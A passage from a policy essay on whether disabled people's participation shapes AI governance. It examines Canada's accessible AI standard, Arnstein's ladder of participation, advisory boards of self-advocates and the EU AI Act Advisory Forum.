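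The licences may also be hard to enforce. The Kenyan lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them, and nobody could promise more. The standard CC BY-SA licence also permits both remixing and commercial use, and a company's lawyers would probably notice that a licence contradicts itself if it keeps the CC BY-SA name but forbids either one.

The study involved three organisations. It can show that people without legal training, given good examples, can turn a community's history into specific conditions in a few hours. It can't show how often this would work elsewhere, whether members would approve the results, or whether AI developers would obey them, because it didn't follow the licences into use. The researchers who taught the leads about licences also assessed how the exercise went, and three of the five work for Microsoft, which develops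 AI. None of the organisations represented people with intellectual disabilities, so the hardest question about support didn't come up.

### Which remedies would work for AI

**Several seats for each group** would help only if different people chose the members in different ways. The autism committee already had separate places for autistic people, parents and organisations, but one official chose all the members. A body writing rules for AI communication aids could let an autistic-led organisation nominate one member and a parents' organisation another, and keep two places for people who speak little or not at all, each with a supporter of their choice. The parent would sit as a parent, declare her own interests, and not be treated as speaking for her son.

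Publishing dissent would take fewer resources and suit almost any kind of body. The organisations that protested about the autism research plan said they liked some parts, disliked others and were divided on the rest. A page of signed minority opinions would have shown Congress which parts were which. European standards bodies already let a few organisations put a formal opinion on record, though they would have to loosen their confidentiality rules before members could read the arguments behind it. Officials could still quote whichever side suited them, but people would be more likely to notice than they are now.

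Fixed terms stop a spokesperson from becoming permanent, but they can make a purge easier. Members of the autism committee serve four years and may serve a second term, but Kennedy replaced all of them at once. If the 21 terms had ended in four batches, he could have replaced only five or six members a year. An AI panel would need staggered terms both to limit purges and because new members take months to learn the work.

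Recall requires an organisation with a membership list and a way to vote. The dwarfism organisation has elections, so it could let members remove a data steward or reopen a licence after a year. Recall does much less for young children, or for the woman who doesn't speak and whose mother wants Seat 3. If the mother voted on her behalf, she would be judging her own performance. A reviewer who isn't a relative and doesn't work for a care provider could visit the daughter each year with someone who knows how she communicates. The reviewer could then tell the panel whether the representative's account of her life matches what they found.

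## How Canada wrote an AI standard under the "nothing without us" rule

Canada has applied some of the disability movement's rules to an AI standard. Accessibility Standards Canada, the federal body whose board is supposed to have a disabled majority, also reserves places for disabled people on the committees that write its standards. Its *CAN-ASC-6.2:2025- Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) is probably the closest thing yet to a test of the self-advocacy model in AI standards. It was a fairly easy test because the subject was disability, so nobody had to be persuaded that disabled people were affected. A committee writing a general risk management standard would have needed persuading.

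### From a guide to a national standard

Specialists at the Inclusive Design Research Centre, part of OCAD University in Toronto, prepared the draft, according to the centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*. The centre's director, Jutta Treviranus, chaired the technical committee that developed the final version. Many of the main ideas had already appeared in a technical guide that Accessibility Standards Canada issued in August 2024 so that organisations could start work before the standard was ready.

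The public could comment on the draft from 6 March to 5 May 2025. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Feedback form for public review* (2025) asked for the section number of each suggestion, what to change, what to replace it with, and why. People could attach audio or video. The online form accepted up to ten comments at a time and couldn't save unfinished responses, but a Word version had neither limit.

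People who didn't want to read the whole draft could use a plain-language overview, but it was misleading on at least one important point. The French text of the draft, Normes d'accessibilité Canada's *ASC-6.2 : Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle accessibles et équitables* (2025), says disabled people "should" not face AI-assisted decisions without their consent and full understanding. In this standard, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" marks a requirement. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Overview of Draft Standard ASC-6.2 Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) said people "must understand and agree". A self-advocate who relied on the overview would have thought the stronger rule was already in the draft, and so would have had no reason to ask for it.

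Many disabled people may not have known that they could comment. A year earlier, Accessibility Standards Canada had paid the same research centre to examine how it makes standards. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *A Review of the Standards Development Process* (2024) drew on work with more than 16 people with disclosed disabilities. Many had not known that the public could help review a draft, and standards work was unfamiliar to them. The researchers held three sessions, two of them built around a board game about how a standard is made. The researchers judged that, by the end, the participants understood the process well enough to propose changes to it. The centre was assessing its own teaching, but this is some evidence against the view that standards are too difficult for the people they affect.

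After the review, the technical committee formally approved the text. The Standards Council of Canada, which accredits the country's standards organisations, then approved it as a National Standard of Canada. That approval confirms that the committee followed an accepted process, but doesn't show that the standard works. Accessibility Standards Canada published the standard on 3 December 2025, the International Day of Persons with Disabilities.

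### Seventeen members

Under the organisation's rules, at least 30% of the experts on its technical committees must be people with disabilities, and 30% must come from other groups seeking equity, including women, Indigenous people and visible minorities. The organisation pays disabled members and provides the accommodations they need. A committee of 17 needs at least six disabled members, because five would be only 29%. About 27% of Canadians have a disability, so the minimum is only slightly higher than their share of the population.

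The organisation says it does much better in practice. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Ministerial Transition Binder (May 2025)* (2025), a briefing for a new minister, reports that 58% of its more than 200 technical experts identify as people with disabilities. If the AI committee matched that average, about ten of its 17 members would be disabled. But the figure covers all the committees together, and the descriptions of the AI committee are vague. The organisation's press release, *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, says the committee consists "primarily" of disabled people and members of equity-deserving groups. A committee with six disabled people and a few women without disabilities would fit that description. OCAD University refers to people with lived experience of the "barriers and opportunities created by AI", which could include almost anyone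 who has applied for a job online.

The published list of members gives names and jobs but doesn't say who is disabled. Members shouldn't have to disclose that in public, but the organisation could publish a total for each committee without identifying anyone. The list does show who employs them:

| Employer | Members | Category on the official list |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 6 | Academic (5), government (1) |
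| Companies and a consultancy | 4 | Business (3), consumer and public interest (1) |
| Public agencies | 3 | Consumer and public interest (2), business (1) |
| Disability federations | 2 | Government (2) |
| Other non-profit organisations | 2 | Academic (1), business (1) |

The official categories are muddled. The "government" members are a college professor and officers of two disability federations, while an adviser from Statistics Canada, a federal agency, is listed under "business and industry". This may be a clerical error, but standards bodies use such categories to show that no single interest controls a committee, and nobody could check this committee's balance from the published list.

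Four of the committee's 17 members, or 24%, work for companies or a consultancy, compared with 55% in Corporate Europe Observatory's count for JTC 21, the committee's European counterpart. At least seven have accessibility or inclusive design in their job title or the name of their office. Two members, including the chair, work at the centre that prepared the draft.

The two federation officers are Kave Noori of the European Disability Forum and Mia Ahlgren of the Swedish Disability Rights Federation. An organisation of disabled people was therefore represented, which is more than the European committee's newsletter showed. But both officers came from Europe. The list includes no Canadian federation of disabled people and no self-advocacy group of people with intellectual disabilities, such as People First of Canada.

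A member could have an intellectual disability without belonging to such a group. But it would not be surprising if no member had one, since a random draw of 17 people would usually include nobody with an intellectual disability. Reserved seats are meant to do better than chance, but the 30% rule treats disabled people as a single group, and people with professional careers in accessibility can fill every reserved seat. Accessibility Standards Canada also chose the members itself. The arrangement therefore partly meets the slogan's claim about who speaks, but does little to meet its claim about who chooses the speaker.

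The gap may have affected the text. The standard relies heavily on informed consent, which it defines as consent from someone with enough information to understand a decision and its possible consequences. Many people with intellectual disabilities also need to talk the decision through with a supporter, which the definition doesn't mention. A bank that followed it could give a man a plain-language leaflet, conclude that he still didn't understand, and ask his guardian instead. A People First group would very probably have noticed the omission, because supported decision-making is central to what self-advocates ask for.

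### What organisations must do and what they only should

The participation rules apply to any organisation that chooses to follow the standard, such as a bank that buys software to screen loan applications.

| Clause | What it covers | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | Disabled people can take part in every role, from creating datasets to governance and monitoring | Shall |
| 11.4.1 | The organisation seeks disabled people's input at every stage, including after launch | Shall |
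| 12 | Its processes include disabled people in governance and decision-making | Shall |
| 12.5.2 | Relevant disabled people or their organisations test a system's accessibility before use, for fair pay | Shall |
| 12.8.3 | National disability organisations help set the level of risk that is unacceptable | Shall |
| 12.1 | Disabled people serve as employees, contractors, and members of boards and committees | Should |

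Clause 10.1 requires only that it "shall be possible" for disabled people to take every role, and the detailed rules under it are mostly about making software and documents accessible. If a blind engineer applied to the bank, its development tools would have to work with her screen reader, but the bank would not have to hire her.

Clause 12 seems to go further, because it requires organisations to include disabled people in governance. But clause 12.1, the detailed governance clause, only recommends giving them places on boards, steering committees and management teams. The bank could argue that it had included disabled people by consulting an outside panel before each decision. An auditor might or might not accept this, because the text supports both readings. So although the standard was written under a reserved-seat rule, it doesn't clearly require other organisations to reserve seats.

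The clause on unacceptable risk may give national disability organisations more influence than an advisory seat would. If the bank has to agree with them on how many wrongful rejections are too many, they can help determine when it must change the system or offer a way round it. They would also speak as organisations with members, rather than through an individual the bank had picked. The clause doesn't cover what happens if the two sides can't agree.

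### People whom better data won't help

The most distinctive idea in the standard is statistical discrimination, the harm that statistical systems do to people far from the average even when the data represent everyone in proportion. (Economists use the same term for something else, judging a person by the average of her group.)

An organisation could miss it by looking only at overall accuracy. Suppose the bank tests two programs for screening job applicants on 1,000 people, ten of whom have rare impairments, the same share as in the population. The first program judges 970 of the other 990 correctly but gets all ten wrong. The second judges 950 of the 990 correctly and gets all ten right. The first is right 97% of the time and the second 96%, so the bank would choose the first, even though it misjudged every applicant with a rare impairment. Testing 100,000 people in the same proportions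 would lead to the same choice.

The standard addresses this in two main ways. Organisations must report results separately for disabled people, which would expose the ten failures. Under clause 11.4.3, they must also let people choose a decision made without AI, or one made with AI that a human directly oversees and verifies. The alternative has to be as quick, cheap and convenient as the automated version, so the bank couldn't make people who refuse the software wait three months. Organisations must also keep staff who know enough about disability to make these decisions well. In one of the standard's examples, a blind student sitting an exam monitored by an eye-tracking camera must be able to ask for a human invigilator without penalty.

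The standard also addresses cumulative harm. Most risk rules concentrate on high-stakes decisions and examine each system separately. If ten minor systems each rank the same woman slightly too low, none may look dangerous, but together they could keep her out of work. The standard therefore requires organisations to count low- and medium-impact decisions too.

The 2024 guide had set a much blunter rule. An organisation could use AI with ordinary precautions if the person's group made up more than half of the training data, and with human oversight if it made up between 20% and 50%. Below 20%, a human had to decide without the tool. Taken literally, this would have ruled out AI decisions about nearly all disabled people, since even a common impairment affects far less than a fifth of the population. The final standard drops these thresholds and instead requires organisations to involve disabled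 people in judging whether each dataset suits each task. An annex gives the example of facial recognition data in which over 90% of the faces belong to people without disabilities. Organisations could use such data to help flight attendants check passports if a person can step in at once, but shouldn't use it to control a building's door if no human can override the system.

The evidence suggests that these ideas came mainly from the research centre, rather than from the presence of disabled people on the committee. Statistical discrimination, human alternatives and paid testing were all in the 2024 guide, before the public saw the draft. The standard's bibliography also lists OCAD University reports from 2021 and 2023 on AI, work and digital equity. The published record doesn't show a disabled member proposing any of the three ideas. The organisation's purpose may also explain much of this,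 because a body set up to remove barriers for disabled people would look for harms to them whoever sat on its committees. The ideas are therefore better evidence for involving people who have spent years working on disability than for giving disabled people committee seats.

### What changed after the public review

Accessibility Standards Canada doesn't appear to have published the comments it received or its replies to them, so comparing the draft with the final text shows what changed but not who caused the changes.

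| Subject | Draft, March 2025 | Final text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted decisions without consent | Should not happen | Shall not happen, and the person must have an equivalent alternative |
| AI offered as an accommodation | The organisation evaluates whether it is accurate enough for the person | The organisation evaluates it "in collaboration with" the person |
| Statistical discrimination | Used without a definition | Defined |
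| Information about AI systems, and ways to give feedback | Must meet a digital accessibility standard | Must also meet a plain-language standard |
| Surveillance | No use of AI to monitor disabled people | No "discriminatory use" of AI for surveillance |
| Replies to complaints | Within 24 hours | "In a timely manner" |

The first four changes strengthen or clarify the text, and the plain-language rule should particularly help people with intellectual disabilities. The last two loosen it. A law firm's summary of the draft, *Accessibility And Artificial Intelligence In The Workplace* (Samuels, 2025), had listed the 24-hour deadline among employers' duties. A later clause still bars organisations from using AI specifically to monitor disabled employees and clients, which limits the loss on surveillance.

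One group's comments are public, so some of the changes can be traced. In its May 2025 review, the Canadian Association of the Deaf objected that organisations aren't expert enough to judge whether an AI accommodation suits the person who will use it. It wanted disabled people to be able to refuse, modify or adapt such systems. The final text includes the person in the evaluation. It also adds a note that warns of harm from AI sign language interpretation in courts and hospitals and recommends that signers be able to switch to a human at any time. Notes in the standard aren't binding, but clause 12.11 requires an alternative, and one of its examples is a deaf person who declines AI interpretation. The association had asked for more attention to sign language throughout the standard, but its review doesn't warn about software replacing interpreters, so someone else may have had more influence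 on the note. Even so, the changes fit the association's request for a right to refuse, and they are the best evidence in the record that people with direct experience influenced the text, though any such influence came from outside the committee.

The Canadian Association of the Deaf also noticed that the draft mentioned pay only for testing, when a system is nearly finished and changes are expensive. The association expected organisations to rely on volunteers before that. The final version requires "meaningful and compensated" engagement in design and development, which seems to meet much of the complaint. It doesn't set the same requirement for general advice on governance, and it doesn't include the share of revenue that the association wanted for Deaf people whose signing helps to train AI interpreters.

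Other requests had no visible effect. The association wanted separate results for each type of disability, and for people with more than one, such as those who are both deaf and blind. The final text requires separate results only for "people with disabilities". If a program worked well for 95 wheelchair users and failed five deaf people, an organisation could report 95% accuracy for disabled people and satisfy the letter of the clause.

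The association also wanted disabled people to run a registry of harms. The standard instead has each organisation keep its own public registry, so a bank would record complaints against itself. The association said there were more than 7,000 federally regulated bodies and called this arrangement self-regulation. The final text requires organisations to send their records to a central monitoring system if someone creates one, but it doesn't say who should.

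The association's most basic objection was to the principle that disabled people should not "lose" rights because of AI. A Deaf tenant whose building has no visual fire alarm doesn't have that protection to lose, and Canadian law excuses employers from accommodations that would cause "undue hardship". The association proposed that disabled people should gain their full rights, but the final standard still refers to avoiding a loss.

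There may have been good reasons for turning these requests down. A standard can't easily override human rights law, and results for a very small group might identify the people in it. But the association would need to see those reasons to answer them, which is why the UN committee wants authorities to explain how they considered people's views. Accessibility Standards Canada had been warned about this problem. In a submission on how the new body should work, ARCH Disability Law Centre (2020), a legal clinic in Ontario, listed the barriers that disabled people had met in earlier standards work in Ontario and Manitoba. They included unrepresentative committees, unpaid work and a failure to tell people what happened to their comments. The Inclusive Design Research Centre likewise advised Accessibility Standards Canada in 2024 to track and publish how it makes decisions. Accessibility Standards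 Canada has acted on pay, and it could fairly easily show what happened to people's comments by publishing a table of comments and replies.

### A standard that nobody has to follow

The standard is voluntary, and Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it. It is meant for federally regulated organisations, including government departments, banks, airlines and broadcasters. Provinces regulate most home care and rented housing, so an organisation that assesses home care applicants or a letting agency that scores tenants would usually fall outside the main audience, although any organisation may use the standard.

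The standard would become binding if the responsible minister made it a regulation, which Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend. In November 2025 Samuels thought this might happen soon and advised employers to prepare. There was no sign of such a regulation by late 2026. Commercial pressure could also push organisations to comply, since auditors can assess them against the standard and government buyers could ask suppliers for proof that they meet it. *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by another law firm, Baker Botts, suggests that the standard may quickly become a market baseline.

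In its press release, Accessibility Standards Canada invites organisations to use the standard "in whole or in part". This makes it easier to start, but it also lets a company adopt the clauses on accessible software, which it may need for other reasons, and skip those on governance and human alternatives. Such a company couldn't honestly claim to meet the whole standard, but it could still mention the standard in its publicity.

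There is little evidence of the standard's use in its first year, and the clearest example comes from the chair's own university. OCAD University's *Spécification technique Indicateur de confiance* (2026), a technical specification for a confidence indicator, starts from statistical discrimination and covers human oversight, feedback and appeals. The version the university released for public comment in March is explicitly non-binding. The university asked readers for examples of which strategies in it had reduced the risks in practice, which suggests that it didn't yet have many.

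Ordinary readers can at least find out what the standard requires. It is free, whereas many standards bodies charge for theirs, and *Summary of standard CAN-ASC-6.2:2025* (Accessibility Standards Canada, 2026) explains it in 19 pages, with a version in American Sign Language. Accessibility Standards Canada has promised to begin a review within four years of publication, by December 2029. That review would do well to start with the public registries, which every organisation that follows the whole standard must keep. Counting the registries would show how many organisations have adopted the standard, and the entries would show whether disabled people had managed to get anything changed.

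## Whether a seat at the table changes what is decided

The public record doesn't connect any disabled member of Canada's AI committee with a particular clause of its standard. People who doubt the value of seats would expect this because, in their view, an authority usually offers a seat after it has made the main decision, such as to buy the software or cut the budget. The new member can then argue only about details. If she objects to the whole plan, the others outvote her, and if she goes along with it, officials can tell critics that affected people took part. Committee work also takes time that she could use to organise protests.

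On this account, a seat can leave a group worse off than no seat, because it makes a bad decision harder to challenge. Power shifts only when somebody can impose consequences on those who hold it: a legislature passes a law, a court stops a programme, workers strike, or people refuse to hand over their data.

### What strikes, resignations and lawsuits achieved

The sceptics have some good examples, such as the 148-day strike by film and television writers in the United States in 2023. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a studio can't require a writer to use AI software, and must tell her if material it gives her came from AI. The writers' union can enforce these contract terms.

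Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a Texas school, the company announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The vote had not stopped the company, and the resignations may not have caused the pause, since public criticism was already heavy.

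These methods work for people who have something to withhold. A studio needs scripts, and Axon wanted respectable names on its board. A letting agency doesn't need anything from an applicant it has already turned down, so she can't strike against its scoring program.

Lawsuits are open to more people, but they depend on existing law. Home care recipients in Arkansas could stop the formula in 2018 because the public had a legal right to be told about new rules and comment on them. Participation and litigation are therefore less opposed than the sceptics suggest, at least where a court will enforce the right to take part.

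### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein is the classic statement of the sceptical case. Arnstein had advised the US housing department on involving residents in its programmes. Cities that received federal money to rebuild poor neighbourhoods had to involve the people who lived there, and Arnstein thought "participation" had come to cover almost anything. She sorted the practices into eight rungs by how much power residents had. The examples here apply her rungs to a city that uses software to rank applicants for social housing.

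| Rung | What the city does |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Puts applicants on a committee with no real function and uses their names in its publicity |
| 2. Therapy | Runs sessions to help rejected applicants cope, as if their anger were the problem |
| 3. Informing | Publishes a leaflet about the software, with no way to reply |
| 4. Consultation | Holds a survey or hearing, with no assurance that the answers will count |
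| 5. Placation | Picks two applicants for a panel of 15 that it can outvote or ignore |
| 6. Partnership | Agrees with an applicants' association that neither side can change the ranking rules alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Gives applicants most of the seats, or a veto, on the body that sets the rules |
| 8. Citizen control | Hands the system and its budget to an organisation that applicants run |

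Arnstein described participation as a ladder, with non-participation on the bottom two rungs, tokenism on the next three, and citizen power on the top three. A lone reserved seat on an advisory panel would usually be on the fifth rung, the highest level of tokenism. She thought officials could easily outvote and outmanoeuvre a few hand-picked members who answered to nobody in their neighbourhood.

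She was more specific than most later critics about what makes partnership work. Residents need an organised base that their leaders answer to, money to pay those leaders for their time, and money to hire and fire their own lawyers, technicians and organisers. Even then, she wrote, power was mostly "taken by the citizens, not given by the city."

Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. A higher rung isn't always better. If people already on the housing list ran the whole system, they might favour themselves over families who apply next year. In *The Snakes and Ladders of User Involvement* (2006), Tritter and McCallum objected that a single scale of power leaves out how people take part and the different kinds of knowledge they bring. The ladder is useful for asking who can overrule whom, but it doesn't measure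 whether anybody got better housing.

### The same charge against AI companies

Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues brought the argument to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguished three things that pass for participation. People do unacknowledged work for AI, such as labelling the pictures in online puzzles that check whether a visitor is human. Companies consult people, often once and briefly. More rarely, designers and a community build a long relationship in which the community has real influence. "Participation-washing" happens when a company does one of the first two and takes credit for the third.

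*Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane, William Isaac and colleagues, is less pessimistic. One of its cases is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that asked its community to read phrases aloud in Māori. It collected about 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days and used it to build its own speech recognition. Te Hiku declined to give the data to outside companies. That would put it near the top of Arnstein's ladder, and it didn't need anyone to grant it a seat. Birhane and colleagues also warn that companies can co-opt participation, and that participation doesn't replace democratic government.

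Meg Young and colleagues, in *Participation versus Scale* (2024), offer a reason why good intentions inside a company may not be enough. Companies want one system to work everywhere, while participation is local and slow. They see a conflict in three places:

- Companies develop AI centrally, while participation is spread across many communities.
- Companies calculate who their public is from data, while communities decide for themselves who belongs.
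- Companies value public input for what it does for the product, while participants think that having a say matters in itself.

Young and colleagues don't consider these conflicts permanent. They argue that participation needs investment of its own, just as companies spent heavily to make AI work at scale.

Harini Suresh, Emily Tseng and colleagues suggest where that money might go in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024). A foundation model is a large general model that other companies adapt for particular uses. Few communities can influence the model itself, and a community that influences only one finished product has to start again with the next. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues propose a layer between the model and the finished products, which they call the subfloor, for one field such as health care or journalism. Suppose forty hospitals use speech software built on the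 same model. Patients with speech impairments could help write one test that the software must pass at all forty. A seat on one hospital's panel would give them far less reach, and a seat on a panel at the model's developer might leave them discussing every use of AI at once.

Someone would still have to enforce the shared test. The disability organisations that Choksi and colleagues studied in 2026 wrote their own conditions for the use of their photographs, but couldn't make AI developers follow them. The hospitals could enforce the test by refusing to buy software that failed it.

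### What happened when self-advocates joined public bodies

A member can attend a meeting without speaking, speak without getting an answer, and get an answer without changing anything. Attendance, speech, response and influence each need different evidence, and research on disability bodies offers much more on the first three than on influence.

England tried the model on a large scale. After its 2001 policy paper on learning disability, every local authority had to set up a partnership board that included people with learning disabilities and family carers. Rachel Fyson, Gordon McBride and Brian Myers found in *Progress with Participation?* (2004) that self-advocates had generally gained places on the boards, but their influence lagged well behind their presence at meetings.

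A decade later, Fyson and Liz Fox found in *Inclusion or Outcomes?* (2014) that making a meeting accessible could conflict with getting strategic work done. A board that meets at a slower pace will cover less of the authority's budget. If officials then settle the budget elsewhere, the board has become more inclusive but lost influence. This can happen even when the chair has followed all the usual advice on support.

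In *Learning Disability and the Limits of Liberal Citizenship* (2007), Marcus Redley and Darin Weinberg studied how people talked in an English "parliament" for people with learning disabilities. Its purpose was to let members speak for themselves, but members often needed help from non-disabled people to make a point that the meeting could hear, follow and use. The more the helpers did, the less clear it was whose point was being made. Redley and Weinberg concluded that the ideal of the independent citizen with a voice fitted these members badly, and that political inclusion also had to make room for care.

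In Australia, Patsie Frawley and Christine Bigby interviewed people with intellectual disabilities who had served on government disability advisory bodies, for *Inclusion in Political and Public Life* (2011). The members found the work hard but rewarding, and they valued practical help and colleagues who treated them as equals. The interviews are good evidence that people with intellectual disabilities can do the job and find it worthwhile, but weak evidence about whether they influence decisions, since a member may feel respected on a body that the minister ignores.

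American research also emphasizes taking part, as in *Participation of Individuals With Developmental Disabilities and Families on Advisory Boards and Committees* (2009), by Caldwell, Hauss and Stark.

None of these studies compared the decisions of bodies that had self-advocates with those of similar bodies that didn't. In England that would have been nearly impossible, because every authority had to have a board. The research therefore doesn't prove whether seats change decisions, but it does show that a seat on a board doesn't automatically bring influence.

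### One hundred and seventy-four advisers

The EU's AI Act created an Advisory Forum to bring outside views to the people who apply the law. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL, a European legal centre that supports non-profit groups, calls the forum the only formal body that gives civil society a set role in guiding how the Act is carried out.

The Forum started late, after applications closed in September 2025. The following April, 30 organisations and five researchers and other individuals complained to the head of the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, that they couldn't find out when the Forum would be set up. The signatories listed in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* include the European Disability Forum, the European Council of Autistic People and the Swedish Disability Rights Federation.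 They wrote that discussions on banned practices and high-risk systems were meanwhile taking place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states. Groups without contacts in Brussels found it hard to contribute.

The Commission named the members on 1 June 2026 in the press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. It chose 174 from more than 700 applicants. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency and three standards organisations, including CEN and CENELEC, also have permanent places (FRA, 2026).

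ECNL counts 36 registered non-profits among the Forum's 174 members, about 21%. ECNL has a member on the Forum and wants more influence for groups like itself, but readers can easily check the figure against the Commission's public register of expert groups. With academics included, the non-commercial share is more than a fifth.

At least one member of the Forum is an organisation of disabled people. CERMI, the Spanish umbrella body, was describing itself as part of the Forum by August, according to Discapnet's *El CERMI presenta su contribución a la consulta de la Unión Europea* (2026). Even ten such organisations would make up less than 6% of the members, although about a quarter of adults in the EU have a disability. On Spain's National Disability Council, CERMI fills 22 of the 44 ordinary seats and the government fills the rest, according to the Consejo Nacional de la Discapacidad's *Memoria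 CND 2024*.

The Forum has little power. *Article 67* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, lets it prepare opinions and recommendations "at the request of the Board or the Commission" but doesn't require either of them to reply. The Commission also appoints the members, who must have "recognised expertise in the field of AI", a condition that could exclude a home care recipient whose expertise comes from having their care set by a formula. Members aren't paid, according to a notice that ECTP, a European construction industry network, published about the call for applications.

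The Forum does have a few useful rights. It elects its own co-chairs, writes its own rules and can set up sub-groups. It must also publish an annual report, which could record advice that the Commission ignored. The Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares requests for new standards or drafts the technical rules it can issue itself (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). But the Commission first requested the current AI standards in 2023, three years before the Forum had any members.

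At its second meeting, on 16 November, the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights group and the other from a Portuguese company that sells AI analytics. The AI Office then presented possible subjects for advice, and members chose between discussing AI companions and AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Both subjects are mainly about AI users, but CERMI still raised the position of AI subjects. Discapnet's *El CERMI pide a la Unión Europea una inteligencia artificial accesible* (2026) reports that CERMI warned about agents that take part in decisions on benefits, jobs and essential services, and asked for explanations that people can understand, a way to complain and real human supervision. It also wanted regulators to assess the combined effects of systems made up of several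 agents.

CERMI objected to AI companions that simulate feelings to keep people talking or that charge them to continue a relationship. It added that the remedy should be safer design, and that nobody should lose access or legal capacity because of a disability. This was a valuable point because a well-meaning official might easily have proposed such a restriction.

CERMI has attended and spoken, but it may not be clear until 2027 whether anyone will respond. The AI Office has drafted a template that certain organisations must use to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights. The duty to make these assessments starts on 2 December 2027, and the draft is open for comment until 15 January, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. CERMI wants the final version to cover accessibility, independent living and respect for a disabled person's own wishes. It will argue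 for this through the public consultation, which is also open to people without a seat at the table.

CERMI also asked for disability organisations to take part before a draft exists. The concern behind this request is old. While the Commission was preparing the European Accessibility Act, Inclusion Europe, which represents people with intellectual disabilities and their families, complained in EU Reporter's *The views of people with disabilities are relevant* that the Commission had given disabled people no information about the draft's content.

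An earlier EU advisory group is a reason not to judge the Forum too soon. When the European Commission sought members for its expert group on AI in 2018, it said the group's work would not commit it to any particular follow-up. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group's 2019 guidelines dropped the term, and he publicly called the result ethics washing. One of his red lines was the scoring of citizens by the state, and five years later the AI Act banned many forms of social scoring. Other people had campaigned for that too, so the ban can't be credited to Metzinger alone, but researchers who ended their study in 2019 would have recorded his effort as a failure.

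### Decisions with no seat to fill

Some of the most important decisions about AI are made where no outsider could claim a seat. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

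Employees will presumably make up the teams, and each company will hire its own auditor. Affected people will take part only if a company decides to include them. Outside auditors may still be an improvement for everybody, because they can examine things that no advisory panel gets to see. But an auditor checks a company against a list, so her findings depend on what the list covers. If it covers cyberattacks and biological weapons but not hiring software, she can approve the company's controls without learning how its models rank disabled applicants.

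A reserved seat inside a safety team would be a poor fit because much of the work is confidential and technical. Affected people would probably gain more from a say in the minimum standards, or from a rule that auditors hear complaints from outside the company. Two months is very little time for either, since it would barely allow for producing an Easy Read version of a long draft, let alone discussing it.

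### Votes, answers, money and agendas

Research from outside AI and disability policy gives a better idea of which powers make a seat effective. The best of it comes from India, where a 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council leaderships for women. Officials assigned the reserved posts effectively at random, so researchers could make a fair comparison. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo studied 265 councils for *Women as Policy Makers* (2004). They used villagers' complaints and requests to see what women and men wanted, then checked what the councils built. In West Bengal, women complained more than men about drinking water and roads, and councils led by women invested more in both. In Rajasthan, women cared more than men about water but less about roads, and councils led by women invested more in water and less in roads.

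A reserved place clearly changed decisions there. But these women led their councils and had a large say over the agenda and the spending, so the result gives little reason to expect that one adviser among 174 would have a similar effect.

Minority voting seats have a more mixed record. German law required certain companies to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, but dropped the requirement for companies founded after August 1994. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded before and after that date. Worker seats didn't raise wages, but companies that had them outsourced less and invested more. Workers could be outvoted every time and still affect some decisions, perhaps because managers regularly had to explain their plans to them.

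The number of reserved seats matters, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a committee of 17 decides by majority, every member in a seat reserved for disabled people backs a proposal, and each of the others has a 30% chance of supporting it. With one reserved seat, the proposal passes about 7% of the time. With six, it passes about 69% of the time. In practice, members persuade one another and six disabled people won't always agree, so the gap could be much smaller, but one member would still have to be very persuasive to have as much influence as six.

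Giving residents control of money also seems to help. Some Brazilian cities let residents decide part of the budget in public meetings. In *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* (2014), Sónia Gonçalves found that these cities spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health between 1990 and 2004, and that infant mortality fell. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from India because cities chose whether to adopt the method, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

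A duty to answer comments does not reliably give affected people influence. American federal agencies must invite comments on most new rules and respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies appeared to change their rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. Businesses can pay for detailed, well-evidenced comments that are hard to dismiss. A benefits claimant with the same right to an answer would need some of the same help. Arnstein made a similar point about hiring one's own technicians.

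There is less direct evidence on agenda rights, meaning the power to decide what a body discusses, but their absence is easy to notice. Axon's board could vote on the drone trial the company brought to it, but could not stop the company from announcing a different plan. A recipient on an Arkansas committee would have needed to add a test of the formula on 200 real cases to the agenda before the launch, and advice on another subject would not have helped her.

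### A fair trial of a reserved seat

A government that wanted to settle the argument could run a trial. Suppose 60 local agencies are about to introduce software that sets home care hours. A draw divides them into three groups of 20, all with the same budget for involving recipients:

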